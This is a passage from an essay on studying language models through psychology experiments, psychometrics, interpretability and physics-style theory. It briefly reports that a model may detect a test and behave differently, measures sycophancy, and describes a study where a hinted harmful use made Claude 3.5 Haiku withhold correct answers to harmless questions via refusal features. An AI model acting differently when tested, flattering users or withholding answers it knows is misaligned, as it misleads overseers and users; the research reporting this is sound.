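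o1 had much less difficulty with rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. On harder versions of the problems, such as sorting words that all began with "i", it again did better on common tasks than on rare ones.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed its length, which gave the researchers something like a reaction time. o1 used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms than on the first-letter ones, even though it got almost all of both right. As with Cummins's multiplying machines, the difference was in the amount of work and could not be seen from the answers alone.

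A related cipher test shows how hard it can be to choose between explanations. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) found that, with a three-place shift, GPT-4o decoded every text made of real words but only 28% of texts made of nonsense words. They suggest that the model had memorised the coded forms of real words. McCoy and colleagues' theory also predicts this gap, because nonsense words are improbable outputs.

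More recently, Dai and Fan (2026) tested counting with different prompts in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They asked 205 models how many identical items were in a sequence, and kept making the sequence longer. A typical model was nearly always right up to about 50 items and then nearly always wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. So most of these models would have little trouble with either 29 or 30.

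Models still seem to favor common numbers when they miscount. Beyond their limits, they often gave round numbers whatever the true count was. The theory fits these errors well, but it doesn't obviously explain why Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was often exactly 100 short, even when it wrote the number out in words. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning, and the median limit was the same. They suggest that written notes don't help because the items are identical, so a model can't connect a running total to a particular place in the sequence.

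Researchers can also use counting to check the distinction between competence and performance inside a network. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven older models lists of 3 to 15 words. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to give a nearby even number when the right answer was odd, while Meta's Llama usually counted too low. But when a model was wrong, a simple formula applied to its internal activity still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% when the researchers scrambled the labels the formula learned from.

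That is quite strong evidence that the networks contained information about the count that didn't reach their answers, which a benchmark would have missed because it would only have recorded that the answers were wrong. It doesn't prove that the networks normally use the information in that form.

### Are a model's probabilities coherent?

Psychologists often compare people's judgements with the rules of probability. One such rule, for any two events A and B, is

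P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Here "A or B" means that at least one of them happens. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts cases with both events twice and cases with only one event once. Subtracting P(A or B) removes every case once, and subtracting P(A and B) removes the second count of cases with both, which leaves zero. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%, of wind at 50%, of both at 30% and of at least one at 70%. The total is 60 + 50 − 30 − 70 = 10 instead of zero, so the four judgements can't all be right, whatever the weather turns out to be. This makes the test especially useful for questions that have no answer key.

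Ku and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked GPT-4 about sets of logically related events and combined its answers into identities like this one. The totals differed systematically from zero, in a pattern that resembled the one in people's answers. Random errors around coherent beliefs would have tended to cancel out.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked for the same judgement many times. Both people's and GPT-4's answers varied most for events they considered moderately likely, and least for those they thought almost certain or almost impossible. One explanation for the human pattern is that people estimate a probability by bringing a few cases to mind. If they consider n independent cases and report the share in which the event happens, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the event's probability in their mental model. This variance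 is largest when p is one half.

GPT-4's answers have the same general shape, but this is weak evidence that it does anything similar. Answers near 0% or 100% have little room to vary, so many kinds of noise would produce a similar curve. The systematic departures from zero are more informative, because the scale's limits don't by themselves explain the pattern across identities.

These results may not hold for newer models. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases largely disappeared from one generation of models to the next, though they note that the later models may have seen the tests in training. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested a related skill, using evidence as it accumulates. All eight setups with extended reasoning improved when they had more evidence, by 40 percentage points on average. Among the basic setups,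 only GPT-4.1 mini clearly improved. But a model could use evidence well and still give four probabilities that don't add up, so the study doesn't show whether newer models are coherent.

### Seeing many things at once

At the algorithmic level, errors can reveal whether a system handles items all at once or one at a time. In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among distractors. A red circle among green circles seems to pop out, however many green circles there are. If the distractors are green circles and red squares, the search takes longer when there are more items, because only the combination of colour and shape identifies the target.

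A standard explanation is that people register colours and shapes all at once, but have to attend to items one at a time to work out which colour belongs to which shape. When they can't do this, they sometimes report combinations that weren't there, such as a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle.

Ku and colleagues report similar results for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models were very accurate when the target popped out, but got worse at finding combinations of features as the number of distractors grew. When describing scenes with several objects, they sometimes attached features to the wrong objects, and did so more often in scenes with more potential for confusion between features.

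This is close to a functional analysis in Cummins's sense. It divides the ability to describe a scene into registering features and assigning them to objects, and the errors suggest that the second part is weaker. It also predicts that adding an object that shares its colour or shape with others will cause more errors than adding one that looks completely different. An overall score for image description would not yield this prediction.

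People can see at a glance how many dots are in front of them only up to about four, and the researchers also found a comparable limit in vision-language models. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), the newer models Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could count dots exactly up to about 150, and usually counted too few beyond that. Photographs were harder, and even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time when there were 61 to 80 objects.

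The improvement may come partly from a different procedure. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, but 3,146 when there were 150 dots. This increase would be consistent with working through the picture piece by piece, in which case a limit on taking everything in at once would no longer apply. But a model could also use more tokens to check an answer it had reached in some other way, so the token count alone isn't enough to establish this.

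### Running hundreds of human experiments

Most machine psychology studies cover a few experiments and models, so researchers can easily reach opposite conclusions about how human-like models are. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models more broadly in *COGGYM*. With help from more than 30 laboratories, they converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments mostly concern everyday reasoning, such as judging what caused an accident, what someone believes or how much blame a person deserves.

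The CogGym system measures how closely a model's answers match people's, not how many are correct. For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the square of the correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers. An R² of 1 means the model's average answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's (or, because of the squaring, exactly opposite to them). To find out how high a score was realistic, the researchers also compared the answers of one half of the human participants with those of the other half.

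| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Newer and larger models generally matched people more closely, but this match improved much more slowly than scores on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have expected a much closer match by now. Among models with public weights, size predicted the match more consistently than release date did.

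Models sometimes differ from people because they reason better, as Ku and colleagues found in choices between gambles. Models that reasoned step by step nearly always chose the option with the highest expected value, and they wrongly predicted that people would be highly rational too. Better reasoning doesn't seem to explain the CogGym results, though. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini also tended to match people more closely in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them. Eleven experiments are too few to rule out this explanation for all 258, and many of the others involve moral or subjective judgements with no correct answer.

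Wu and colleagues also checked whether unreliable human data explained the mismatch between models and people. They repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same experiments. Gemini's familiarity with the published studies didn't seem to matter much either. It named the exact paper from the experimental materials in 29 of 175 cases, but it didn't match people significantly better on the studies it came closer to identifying.

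Researchers found these differences by giving psychologists' experiments to models, so the experiments are still worth running. But the differences are a reason to check each finding about people before assuming that it applies to a model. A high R² also wouldn't settle the separate question of whether a test measures the same quality in people and models.

An average R² has some of the same weaknesses as a benchmark score. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others, sometimes within the same paper. Many of the original studies varied one factor at a time to separate the parts of an ability, and averaging loses this information. Wu and colleagues suggest examining the individual conditions, which might show, for example, that a model correctly infers what people want but not how much effort their actions take.

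## Do psychological tests measure the same thing in a model as in a person?

A score on an extraversion test measures extraversion only if extraversion is what makes the score high or low. Psychologists have spent decades checking this for people, but their checks rely on how people differ from one another, so the results may not hold for a language model. Personality questionnaires have held up much worse on models than tests of reasoning about beliefs. The belief tests have held up fairly well on recent models, although the models may pass them in a different way from people.

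### How psychologists validate a test

Psychologists first need a test to be reliable. The same person should get about the same score next month, or on a reworded version, and questions about the same quality should give similar results. Reliability isn't enough, because a test can consistently measure the wrong thing. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) describes the kinds of evidence psychologists combine to establish construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to. They check whether the questions cover the quality, how people arrive at their answers, whether the answers group together as the theory predicts, and whether the scores are related to other things as they should be. They also consider the consequences of using the test.

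All of this work concerns a particular population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the example of a personality questionnaire for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Its designers write questions, give them to a sample of such adults, and estimate how strongly each question is related to each trait. They then revise the questions and try again. The usual model of an answer is

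X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer to one question and ξ is the person's true level of the trait. The loading λ measures how much the answer changes with the trait, α is a baseline, and ε is noise. If λ is zero, the answer carries no information about the trait.

To compare two groups, psychologists also need measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers regardless of group. Suppose equally extraverted people in two countries answer a question about parties differently because parties are more formal in one country. A difference in average scores could then come from the question rather than from extraversion.

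A model can get a human-looking score even when the test items have a loading of zero. Suppose it answers 4 out of 5 to every statement, including "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second statement is scored in reverse, so its 4 becomes a 2 and the average is 3. Human averages on one standard questionnaire range from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like a typical person. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers have found this pattern in real models.

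In *Is Machine Psychology here?* (2024), Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues proposed seven requirements for giving human psychological tests to language models and used them to assess 25 recent studies. The studies lacked suitable methods for establishing reliability and construct validity. Many were not reproducible, and it was unclear how much irrelevant influences, such as test material in the training data, had affected the results. Löhn and colleagues concluded that researchers should redefine psychological constructs for language models instead of adopting the human ones.

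Measurement invariance is a demanding standard, however. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) notes that psychologists often fail to establish it even between human populations, and argues that it is irrelevant to how well a model can play a character. That seems right if the goal is only a convincing character, but invariance is still needed to claim that a model is more agreeable than the average person.

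### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The tester then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Children usually start to answer correctly at around four.

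Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new stories of this kind, so that models could not have memorised them. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman found that small changes could defeat an earlier model, GPT-3.5. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 did not account for the person seeing the popcorn. Lin describes a similar study in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it.

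These results suggest that the models had learned the usual plot rather than how beliefs work. They aren't conclusive, because a model could understand beliefs and still not realise what transparency implies. Keller and Eisenmann note that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Adults also sometimes fail on altered versions of the stories.

Newer models handle most of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new variations based on Ullman's principles and gave them to models including GPT-5 and Claude. Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 questions with extended reasoning on, and on 4 of 14 with it off. All the models got full marks on the basic Sally and Anne stories.

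Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of variation. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu should be able to see the flower on returning if it is in plain view. Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think these questions are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. But it isn't explicit in the story that the flower is visible, so I would want to see how many people give Claude's answer before treating it as a failure to understand beliefs.

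A model can also differ from people by avoiding an error they tend to make. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 rated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. Adults who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief and 0% to the one that held the object. If the test measured the same process in both, we would expect GPT-5 to show at least a trace of the human error.

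Stories also test only what a model predicts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models don't always act on their own correct predictions. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore used games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computerised employer decides whether to inspect and adapts to the player's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people.

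The games also have validity problems. When Sohail and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before each choice, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Something other than accurate prediction must have raised the payoff. The model may have earned more by switching between working and shirking more often, since groups that switched more tended to earn more.

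The most direct evidence of how a model passes the test comes from studying a model's internals. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It compared false-belief stories with stories about photographs that show an object where it used to be, and with Python code in which a copy of a list keeps its old values after the original changes. All three tasks require the model to distinguish an old record from the current state, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind.

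Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. They copied the activity of one head at a time from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer. Largely the same heads mattered in all three tasks. The researchers then extracted a pattern of activity from the photograph stories and added it while the model processed text about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers about as much as a pattern from the belief stories did.

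In people, by contrast, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. So the model may reach an answer with a general method for tracking outdated information, while a person reaches the same answer partly with processes for thinking about minds. This is good evidence about one fairly small model, but Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some processes specific to beliefs. The patterns transferred much less completely to the code task, which suggests that the overlap is only partial.

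### Personality questionnaires

The most common personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People's scores predict important outcomes, including divorce and how long they live, but are much worse at predicting particular actions. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites a review which found that, in people, questionnaires and behavioural measures of the same quality, such as self-control or attitude to risk, correlate at only about 0 to 0.20. So if a model's answers poorly predict its behaviour, that alone doesn't show that it differs from a person.

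Models give fairly stable answers if the wording stays the same. But Lin cites models that agree they are introverts and also agree they are extroverts, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models' answers don't group into the five personality traits as people's do. Their answers also reveal little about their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' answers with their behaviour in closely matched scenarios, and found that a model's score often didn't predict how its behaviour ranked among the other models'.

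Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the Big Five were too broad. They instead asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then had the models play the game. The other tasks tested honesty about confidence, sycophancy (giving in to someone else's view) and implicit bias.

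When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias, a figure within the usual human range. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relationship between intentions and behaviour overall.

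The models stated fairly similar intentions about sycophancy in both arrangements, but their behaviour differed between the two. Answering the questions seems to have changed what the models did next, so the questionnaire was partly creating the behaviour it appeared to predict. Results from separate conversations are therefore a better guide to how a model will treat customers when their conversations don't include the questionnaire.

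The questions may still have been too closely tied to human traits. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things that language models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Contreras put each question to 25 models 30 times and found five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the questions on a scale agree, was very high, at 0.93 or more out of 1.

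Contreras then collected 2,500 of the models' responses to ordinary requests. Human volunteers rated some of the responses for the same five traits, and three AI judges rated all of them. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with the human ratings, while the human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

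With only 25 models, the estimates for individual traits are imprecise. Verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, may be an exception to the near-zero average, but even for that trait the models' answers barely predicted how many words they wrote. The human ratings were also noisy, but not enough to explain an average so close to zero. The results show high reliability without validity.

### Tests that the participant has already read

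A published questionnaire is probably in a model's training data, along with its scoring rules and articles about what the scores mean. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for this problem, called contamination, in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, using four popular questionnaires. When they hid the most important word in each question, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When they asked for a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.1 points per question on five- or six-point scales, where random answers would miss by about two.

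Only some of this shows memorisation. A person who had never seen the questionnaire could guess that "talkative" has to do with extraversion, and could fake a high score. When Han and colleagues asked the models to reconstruct a question from just the questionnaire's name and the question's number, the average model's answer was no closer to the real question than a general definition of the trait. GPT-5 did considerably better, so it probably had memorised a good deal. But a model could easily work out what even a new questionnaire measures, which is a separate threat to validity.

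Psychologists have a milder version of the problem. People often do better when they retake an intelligence test, and those who earn money from online studies may see the same puzzle many times. Psychologists can keep tests confidential, write alternative versions or recruit people who haven't taken part before. Recruiting new participants doesn't work for a given model, because every copy has had the same training. New questions help, but familiar plots can still mislead a model, as Claude's answer about the flower suggests. A model may also detect a test and behave differently.

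Researchers who study animals and infants have more experience with participants who succeed for the wrong reason. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse was responding to tiny movements that questioners made without realising it. Experimenters now often make sure the animal's handler doesn't know the right answer, and in some infant studies parents close their eyes so they can't influence where the baby looks.

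With a language model, the unintended cue is usually in the wording. The equivalent control keeps the familiar wording but changes the right answer, as Ullman did with the transparent bag. Kosinski took another precaution from the same tradition by using a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis.

A bad test can also hide an ability. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the example of dogs, which seemed unable to keep track of hidden objects until later research showed that the container was distracting them and they were following it instead. Researchers who change a story to expose a weakness in a model therefore need to check that they haven't also made the story confusing for an unrelated reason.

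### Who is the participant?

Sohail and colleagues list 251 people and 2,099 language model participants, which were separate runs of a few models under different instructions. Counting runs as participants is reasonable for comparing one particular model with people, which is mostly how they used the runs. It would be a mistake to treat the runs as 2,099 independent examples of what language models are like.

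Survey researchers face the same issue when they interview many pupils from a few schools, since pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the statistician Leslie Kish's design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers from each group, and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers from each of 10 models, and answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 99 = 30.7, so the 1,000 answers estimate the average across models about as precisely as 1,000 / 30.7 ≈ 33 independent answers would. Ignoring this correlation would make the error margins about five and a half times too narrow.

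Asking each model more questions would hardly help. With 1,000 answers from each of the 10 models, the 10,000 answers would still be equivalent to only about 33 independent answers. Doubling the number of models to 20, with 100 answers each, would raise that figure to about 65.

Answers to the same prompt can also be similar because they share that prompt. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Gemini models, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses. The main findings kept their direction after correction for this correlation, but the published error margins were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

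The right correction depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about:

| What the researcher samples | What the results can describe |
|---|---|
| Many seeds, with one prompt and one model | How that model responds to that prompt |
| Many prompts, with one model | How that model responds to prompts of that kind |
| Many models | How models of that kind differ or what they have in common |

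Kocielnik and colleagues calculated their correlations within each model, across different settings and instructions, so a high correlation doesn't mean the questionnaire can distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one. Contreras compared models with each other and counted each model once, no matter how many times it answered.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that accounts for similar answers within a group. The method works less well with few groups. GYROval warns that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate may have a rate of 8% to 12%. Models from the same company may also share data and training methods, so 20 models may not be 20 independent cases. The models also aren't a random sample of a fixed population, since companies keep releasing new ones.

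### New constructs or old ones?

One response to these problems is to develop new constructs for models. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose measuring qualities that needn't correspond to any human trait, such as how easily a user can talk a model into a false claim.

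Contreras's results show that new constructs don't solve the problem by themselves, but they don't refute the approach. Contreras based the questions on documented behaviour, but the five traits came from the models' answers about themselves. Traits derived from what models do might predict behaviour better.

The alternative is to keep the human constructs and validate them again for models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, tried this with a questionnaire about whether shoppers find product recommendations useful and easy to use. They reported that the answers of four older models, from GPT-3.5 to LLaMA-3, generally met the usual criteria for validity. But the answers varied so little that the researchers had to start each run with a random answer to a random question, then show the model all its previous answers as it continued. A model could produce much of the expected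 pattern just by keeping its later answers consistent with the first, so the evidence for validity is fairly weak.

Lin lets the claim determine how much evidence is necessary. A researcher who uses a model to sort survey responses may only need to show that it agrees with human coders. Anyone who compares a model's average score with people's must first establish measurement invariance. This seems more useful than a general rule for or against human tests, since a false-belief story can be a good test of whether a model tracks who knows what, even if it is poor evidence of a human-like theory of mind.

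The same problem affects tests of ability. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists often explain this with a general factor of intelligence. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, but Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind their scores seemed largely to reflect the models' size. This is a bit like testing children aged 4 to 14 together and finding a "general ability" that mostly reflects their age.

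Kearns built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several underlying abilities, and these influence its scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the results from a public leaderboard better than the standard factor model did. It also predicted scores on benchmarks that Kearns had left out better than a rival method from computer science. Predicting new results is a demanding check on a construct, and researchers can apply it to AI models without first deciding how human the models are.

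## Does full access to a network make physics or biology a better guide than psychology?

Much of the difficulty with psychological tests is that researchers have only the answers as evidence. Someone who has a network's weights can also look inside it, change it and run it again, which is the sharpest difference between studying a network and studying a person. Physics has become a good guide to how networks train, and biology to what causes some of their behaviour. But even full access hasn't produced an account of how a large model works as a whole, and most researchers don't have it for the leading models.

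### What a researcher can do with the weights

Psychologists assign people to groups at random because no two people are alike, and with enough participants the groups will be similar on average. A researcher studying a network can instead make two exact copies of it, give them prompts that differ by one sentence, and attribute any difference in their calculations to that sentence. The researcher can then reset both copies, but a psychologist can't return a person to their state before a test. The researcher can also record the activity of every unit, alter a single connection, or train the network again from the same starting weights on slightly different data. Psychologists have only rough equivalents, such as studies of identical twins or of patients with brain injuries.

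The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* presents the optimistic view that neural networks ought to be comparatively easy to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built.

The discovery of induction heads illustrates what full access allows. According to Holtzman and colleagues, the work began with the observation of a behaviour: Transformers copy text from their prompts. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic looked for the parts responsible in very small Transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues extended the work to larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

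The parts turned out to be attention heads. Each head computes a "query" for the current position in the text and compares it with a "key" for every earlier position. It takes most of its information from the positions where the two match best. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Pemberton", and the word "Mrs" appears again several pages later. A head in an early layer has already labelled each word with the word before it, so "Pemberton" carries the label "came after Mrs". An induction head in a later layer matches the current "Mrs" to that label and makes "Pemberton" more likely as the next word. This also works on random strings that the network has never seen, so researchers can find induction heads by showing a network the same random string twice.

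Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads produced a broader ability, in-context learning, which means predicting a text better the more of it the network has processed. They saved copies of their networks throughout training and found that induction heads formed in a short period early on, when in-context learning also improved sharply.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning or merely appeared at the same time, the researchers changed the architecture slightly and trained the networks again. The change let each key include information about the previous word, which makes induction heads easier to form. The improvement then came earlier. It also appeared in networks with a single layer, which normally can't form induction heads and don't show it. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small trained networks and found that removing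 induction heads caused most of the loss of in-context learning. The evidence for causation was strong in the small, simplified networks, but the evidence in larger ones was mostly correlational. A developmental psychologist who notices that two abilities appear at the same age can't test whether one causes the other by raising the same child again with one part of the brain wired differently.

Companies can run similar experiments on their commercial models. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

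The answers alone make it hard to tell whether the model could no longer identify the right option or could identify it but didn't give it. Goel and colleagues looked at the model's features, patterns of internal activity that each seem to stand for one thing. Features that detect harm were interacting with a feature linked to refusal, and this reduced certain heads' attention to the correct option. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature but left the harmful sentence in place, accuracy rose to 93%. They describe the work as preliminary, but they did what a causal experiment should do: they changed only the proposed cause, and this nearly removed the behaviour.

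### The case for physics

Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that the main obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Physicists usually have to infer the laws of motion from observation, whereas deep learning researchers choose the architecture, the data and the training rule themselves, and can record every weight at every step. Even so, it is very hard to work out what happens when billions of weights change together.

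Bell and Kampman also started from complexity, but they turned to psychology. Simon and colleagues point out that physicists have long dealt with complexity, often by describing a gas or liquid as a whole instead of following its molecules. The proposed theory, which they call learning mechanics, would likewise describe overall quantities such as a network's loss.

Physics had served as a model for machine learning before Bell and Kampman wrote. In *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019), Jessica Forde and Michela Paganini used a case study from physics to argue that researchers should test hypotheses about the basic building blocks of networks and report how uncertain their results are. Their proposal was bottom-up, whereas Bell and Kampman recommended top-down theories.

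Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and they can learn about real networks by analyzing infinitely large ones. Some overall quantities follow simple laws, theorists have begun to explain the effects of training settings, and very different networks often turn out alike. The work on laws and training settings is the easiest to judge, because it yields numerical predictions that people already use.

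#### Scaling laws

The best-known laws predict the loss of a network from its size, the amount of data and the amount of computing. Simon and colleagues rely on measurements that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. For size, the law is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters, and N_c and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. The law holds when the network has enough data and training time that only its size limits its performance.

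Kaplan and colleagues found that α was about 0.076 for their language models. Doubling a network's size therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^(−0.076) is about 0.95. The percentage is the same whether the network grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Halving the loss would take a network about 9,000 times as large.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

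log L = α log N_c − α log N

The law is a straight line if we plot log L against log N. A company can train several small networks, draw the line and estimate the loss of a much larger network before paying to train it. Later versions of the law add a constant because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss can't fall to zero.

Simon and colleagues compare these laws to Kepler's, which described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. Nobody can yet reliably calculate α in advance from the data and the architecture, so in Cummins's terms a scaling law is still only an effect. It also leaves out much of what people want to know about a model, such as whether a 5% lower loss comes from better arithmetic, better guesses about punctuation or small improvements in everything.

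#### Tuning a large network by experimenting on small ones

Researchers also have to choose the learning rate, the step size η in gradient descent. Training takes too long if η is very small and becomes unstable if it is too large. With the usual settings, the best value falls as networks get wider (more units per layer). A value that works for a small network may therefore make training unstable in a large one, and testing many values on the large one would be extremely expensive.

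Width matters because a unit adds up the inputs from all n units in the layer below, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the total grows only in proportion to √n. But a training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so their changes reinforce each other and the change in the total grows in proportion to n.

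Suppose every input is 1 and every weight moves by 0.001 in the same direction. With 1,000 inputs, the weighted sum changes by 1, but with 10,000 it changes by 10, which could easily disrupt what the rest of the network has learned. To keep the change at 1 with 10,000 inputs, the researcher has to move each weight by only 0.0001.

Theorists express this rule as

η = η₀ × width^c

In the example, c is −1 and η₀ is 1. A researcher finds the best η₀ by trial and error on narrow networks, then uses the formula to get η for a wide one. The right value of c depends on the type of layer and the training method. Theorists derive it by finding the values that would let an infinitely wide network keep learning new internal features while its activity stays bounded.

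Greg Yang and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training Transformers of different widths on the same text. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. With the settings from the theory, the best η₀ stayed nearly the same, so they could find it on a small network and use it on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory strictly applies to infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

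Psychological tests of networks would be very unlikely to reveal this rule. The rule helps engineers train a network, but they can't use it to predict whether the finished network will flatter its users. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They illustrate the problem by inviting readers to write a mathematical function that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values.

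### The case for biology

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field "is trying to be the biology of AI". Interpretability researchers study the structures that training produced, much as biologists study those that evolution produced. Nanda compares having a network's full mathematics to having a record of every neuron and connection in someone's brain without knowing what the record means.

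The field has had success in explaining particular behaviours, including copying and the withheld answers, but it has done much worse at explaining whole networks, even tiny ones. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, trained to do simple tasks. One of them takes in ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second-largest. It has 16 internal units and 432 parameters. The researchers made a substantial effort to understand this network fully and failed. The largest network they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

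Hilton's definition of understanding is stricter than most interpretability researchers would require. An explanation must let a researcher estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure instead of running it on examples. Without any analysis, a researcher could guess that a network choosing between ten positions will be right 10% of the time, but that is a very poor estimate. Full understanding requires an explanation that leaves so little about the accuracy surprising that the training process can account for the rest.

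Yet even a much easier goal is out of reach. Hilton writes that it would be a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as well as one can by running it on random examples with the same amount of computing. Running it on examples is a behavioural test, and for this purpose it still works better than reasoning from the weights. Reasoning from the weights would be more valuable for rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure.

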